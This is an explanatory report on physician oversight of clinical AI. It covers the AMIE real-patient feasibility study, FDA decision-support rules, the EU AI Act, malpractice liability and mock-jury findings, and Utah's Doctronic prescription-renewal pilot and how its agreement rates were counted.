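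### AMIE with real patients

AMIE has since interviewed real patients, but under a different kind of supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) enrolled 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every chat live by screen sharing and could stop it if she saw a risk of harm. The clinician at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

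The supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats. They spoke up in three cases: to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as upcoming. The true rate of stops could still be about 3%, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care.

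AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know who had written each management plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could read AMIE's list before the visit, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done without it. The study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved their care.

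Live supervision also uses more physician time, because one physician watches the chat and another clinician still sees the patient. It was a sensible precaution for a first study, but a clinic that is short of doctors could not do it routinely. The study doesn't test the time-saving arrangement in which a physician approves the advice later, so the evidence on that arrangement still comes from actors.

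### Evidence, time and remaining errors

| Design | Tested on | Physician time | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Written cases only | Probably little extra | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Physician first, AI second | Written cases only | About a minute more per case than AI first | Mistakes the AI copies from the physician |
| AI first, physician second | Written cases only | The shorter of the two orders | AI mistakes that the physician anchors on |
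| Physicians and models combined | Written cases only, with simulated groups | Another diagnosis for each added physician | Cases that every member misses |
| One model in several roles | Written cases only, without physicians | None | The model's own blind spots |
| Models reviewing models | Written cases only, without physicians | None | Shared mistakes, and good advice that a weak reviewer deletes |
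| Approval before release | Actors | About 40% less than a text consultation | Wrong diagnoses that the physician approves or introduces |
| Live supervision | 100 real patients, without a comparison group | An extra physician for the whole chat | Harms too rare to appear in 100 chats |

Penda's tool in Kenya, which comments on a plan the clinician has already written, resembles the AI-second design and has had much larger trials with real patients. But it flags problems in the plan instead of offering a full opinion of its own, so those trials don't show how Everett and colleagues' design would work in a clinic.

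The warning trial provides the most direct evidence on catching errors, because physicians in both groups faced advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Review by a second model has weaker evidence, but it takes no physician time and can supply missing steps. A hospital could use both and also ask the physician to note her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, since each measure covers a weakness of the others. Researchers have not tested them together, and a physician who knows that three models have already checked an answer may check it less carefully herself.

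Physicians also sometimes skip optional checks. In the Boston study, clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the visits, and for 16 of these (27%) they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The guardrailed version sends the patient nothing until a physician has acted, but the physician could still approve a message without reading the transcript.

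## Who is responsible when a physician must check the AI?

Physicians miss many AI errors and sometimes skip checking the AI's advice. Regulators still rely on that check, and US medical boards hold the physician responsible for the decision. Courts have heard very few cases about clinical AI, so physicians can only guess how a judge or jury would treat them.

### What regulators and medical boards require

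In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the advice helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
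2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it as a device. A tool that uses published guidelines to answer typed questions may meet all four, in which case its maker can release it without FDA review, and the doctor's check partly replaces that review.

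Until January 2026, software had to offer a list of treatment options to stay outside the FDA's device rules. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A doctor who sees only one option has nothing on the screen to compare it with, so reviewing the basis for it matters more.

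To make that review possible, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and how they built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The agency also thinks that a doctor may be unable to review advice independently when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical". The term would probably cover a sepsis alert but not a question about next month's cholesterol tablets.

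These conditions concern what the software makes possible. A company can link to every source even if few doctors open the links. A doctor can also open every link and still miss the error, as in the invented case of the dialysis patient.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on both the developer and the hospital. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not yet bind hospitals. The Act originally applied them to medical devices from August 2027, and in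 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline individual US doctors, adopted a policy in 2024 that holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Under the policy, physicians should be able to explain why they followed the AI's advice and should record their reasons when they depart from it. Following the advice without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The policy is a model for state boards and does not have the force of law.

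### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In a malpractice case, the court considers whether the physician did what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same situation. This is the *standard of care*. Using AI does not change the test, but it can change the evidence:

| | Physician follows the AI | Physician rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Liable for harm if a careful physician would have rejected the advice | Usually nothing to sue over |
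| AI is right | Usually nothing to sue over | Liable for harm if a careful physician would have acted on the advice, with the AI's output as evidence against her |

Richard Anderson runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States. In the KevinMD podcast episode *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), he warns that physicians take a legal risk when they follow AI advice that diverges from the current standard of care. Suppose an AI recommends twice the usual dose of a drug, for a good reason specific to the patient. If the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient does badly, she can defend herself by pointing to ordinary practice. If she gives the double dose and it harms the patient, she has to justify an unusual decision. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to reject unusual advice, even when it improves on current practice.

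Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in the law school's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because no one has asked them to decide.

In the meantime, researchers have used mock juries. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes a study that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. Participants judged simulated lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a CT scan. In one case the patient suffered irreversible brain damage from a bleed, and in the other the patient died of lung cancer. In some versions an AI had flagged the problem, and in others it had also found nothing.

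When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bettelheim does not give the percentages for cases where the AI agreed, so readers cannot tell how much its disagreement added. Many people might blame a radiologist for a missed cancer whether or not an AI had spotted it. A simulation also leaves out much of a real trial, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often doctors would lose in court.

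Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. To see why the rate matters, suppose an AI flags 100 scans, only ten of which show a bleed. A radiologist correctly dismisses the 90 false alarms, follows up nine of the bleeds and wrongly dismisses one. She judged 99 of the 100 scans correctly, but only the patient whose bleed she dismissed sues, so the jury sees just the one scan on which the AI was right and she was wrong.

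The radiologist could protect herself by ordering more tests whenever the AI flags something. In the example, she would order tests for 90 healthy people to avoid missing one bleed. Bernstein worries about this defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. He and his colleagues have also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, though Bettelheim questions whether doctors have time to do it.

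The AMA wants to move some responsibility to other parties. In October 2026 it proposed dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. It also objected to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party cover another's legal losses. In November it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

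The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from these changes, but its argument has merit. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases and correct it, while a doctor sees one answer at a time. But protecting doctors from all liability would go too far, because it would remove one of their reasons to check the AI's answers.

### The case against relying on the clinician

Clinician review can make a doctor responsible for errors she has little chance of preventing. The endocrinologist Toro-Tobon describes may harm the patient whether he accepts the AI's flag or overrides it. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that people place too much responsibility on the human because they assume that person controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

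Others may also take less care because a physician will check the AI. A developer may release a tool with known weaknesses, and a hospital may skip its own testing. Experiments in which physicians caught fewer than half of the planted errors suggest that this confidence in the physician's check is often misplaced. When an AI is very accurate, a reviewer can introduce more errors than she removes.

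Each of the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for real oversight can be missing in practice:

- *Knowledge*: The clinician has to know how the system tends to fail. A doctor who knows that LLMs often leave out essential steps will read a plan differently from one who looks only for false statements.
- *Time*: Careful checking can take as long as doing the work without the AI.
- *Authority*: If a hospital ranks its staff on how many AI alerts they resolve, a junior doctor may hesitate to overrule one.
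- *Ability to intervene*: AMIE's supervisors couldn't ask the patient a quick question.

The EU's rule on hospitals covers most of this list but does not mention time, which is probably the most expensive item. If a hospital doesn't give its doctors time to check the AI's advice, the review adds little safety, and the doctors still carry the legal risk.

### The case for keeping the clinician

A clinician can gather information that the AI lacks. In the urinary infection example, the doctor could find the kidney disease that nobody had entered into the tool. She can also press on a painful abdomen, notice that a patient seems confused, or ask a daughter whether her father really takes his tablets.

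Patients can hold a physician to account. She can explain her decision to them, and a court can order compensation. A medical board can suspend her licence, but it cannot discipline software in the same way. Accountability gives her a reason to check the AI's advice carefully, although it can't help her recognise an error in a field she doesn't know.

These advantages are greatest when the clinician has contact with the patient. A remote reviewer who reads only what the AI has written knows little more about the patient than the AI does. She may still have better judgment, but the case for keeping her depends more on how often she is right when the AI is wrong.

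### Utah's test of prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can phase out physician review. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules for 12 months while it collects data, under terms set out in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

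A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system searches a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks her why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. It approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

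The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Physician review becomes lighter as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, but afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. The agreement lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as one of the measures for judging each phase, but sets no minimum that Doctronic has to reach.

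### The 99.2% figure

In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them. Doctronic's two founders were among the researchers.

The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the consultations. So in at least 18%, or about 91 patients, their diagnoses differed but their plans still counted as a match. This can happen with minor illnesses, since a cold and a mild sinus infection may both be treated with rest and fluids. A matching plan is therefore weak evidence that the AI identified the illness correctly.

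None of the 500 urgent care consultations tested the AI on renewing prescriptions, the job Utah was about to give it. In urgent care, the main task is to work out what a new symptom means. A patient renewing a long-term prescription usually has a diagnosis already, and the dangers are a new drug interaction, an overdue blood test or a change in her health.

### What the physicians thought of the renewals

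In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

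The 97% is higher partly because of how Doctronic counted. A second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody sought one on the renewals that the first physician had approved. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every renewal and been as strict as the first. The published figures imply that both would have queried 3% of the renewals and the first alone another 6%. The second alone would also have queried about 6%, leaving about 85% that both approved. The same AI could therefore have an agreement rate of 97%, 91% or about 85%, depending on whether agreement requires approval from either physician, from the first or from both.

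Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and the first physician would query about 65 of them. In phase one, the physician can get a missing laboratory result before the patient receives the drug, but in phase two the prescription will already have gone to the pharmacy.

Physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious, and the state welcomed that caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more medications. But a change that reduces needless referrals may also prevent some necessary ones, and the earlier agreement figures would not apply to the altered system.

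### Can agreement justify removing review?

Low agreement between an AI and its reviewers is a good reason to keep reviewing, while high agreement shows that they make similar decisions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That standard is low if the reviewers often disagree with each other, and meeting it doesn't show who is right.

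The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss whatever it had missed. The approved list included flecainide, the heart drug that increased deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Suppose a patient who takes it has had a heart attack since his last prescription, and tells the AI only that he spent a few days in hospital. If the AI doesn't ask why, it may recommend renewal, and a physician who reads its notes may approve. This dangerous decision would count as agreement between the physician and the AI.

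Access to the patient's medical record could prevent some of these mistakes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring this access and compared the benefits with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. An AI that asks about side effects and other drugs may be more careful than a busy clinic. Testing this would require comparing the AI's renewals with ordinary ones, but the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group. The state has since listed better access to records among its changes to the pilot.

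The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high agreement rate. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

An average can hide rare but serious errors. The five-month results probably cover no more than 250 patients, because the pilot was still in phase one. The list has about 190 drugs, so that is little more than one patient per drug. A disagreement about an allergy tablet counts the same as one about a blood thinner, although a mistake with the blood thinner could kill someone. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot.

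The same page reported no serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription in that period, so the record can't show what would have happened without that review.

Utah has set numerical targets for two later pilots. Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports. Doctronic's 91% would miss both companies' agreement targets, and its 97% would meet only Nolla's.

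Legion could meet the strict target for its first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, and the true disagreement rate could still be about 4%. A more informative test would have physicians decide from the full record before they see the AI's recommendation. Researchers could also add invented patients for whom renewal would be dangerous and count how many of those renewals the AI approves.

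### Who answers for a renewal that nobody checked

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a provider merely because her name appears on renewals that the AI authorised, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But TechTarget reports that Mello considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. State officials have since listed changes to the terms and conditions that clarify liability.

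The state's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials did not suspend the pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued a day later, pointed out that physicians were reviewing every recommendation. Their review addresses the board's concern only for phase one, and by July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

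The FDA may also have authority over fully automated renewals. Its exemption for decision support covers software that advises a health professional who can review the basis for the advice, and these renewals involve no such professional. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.
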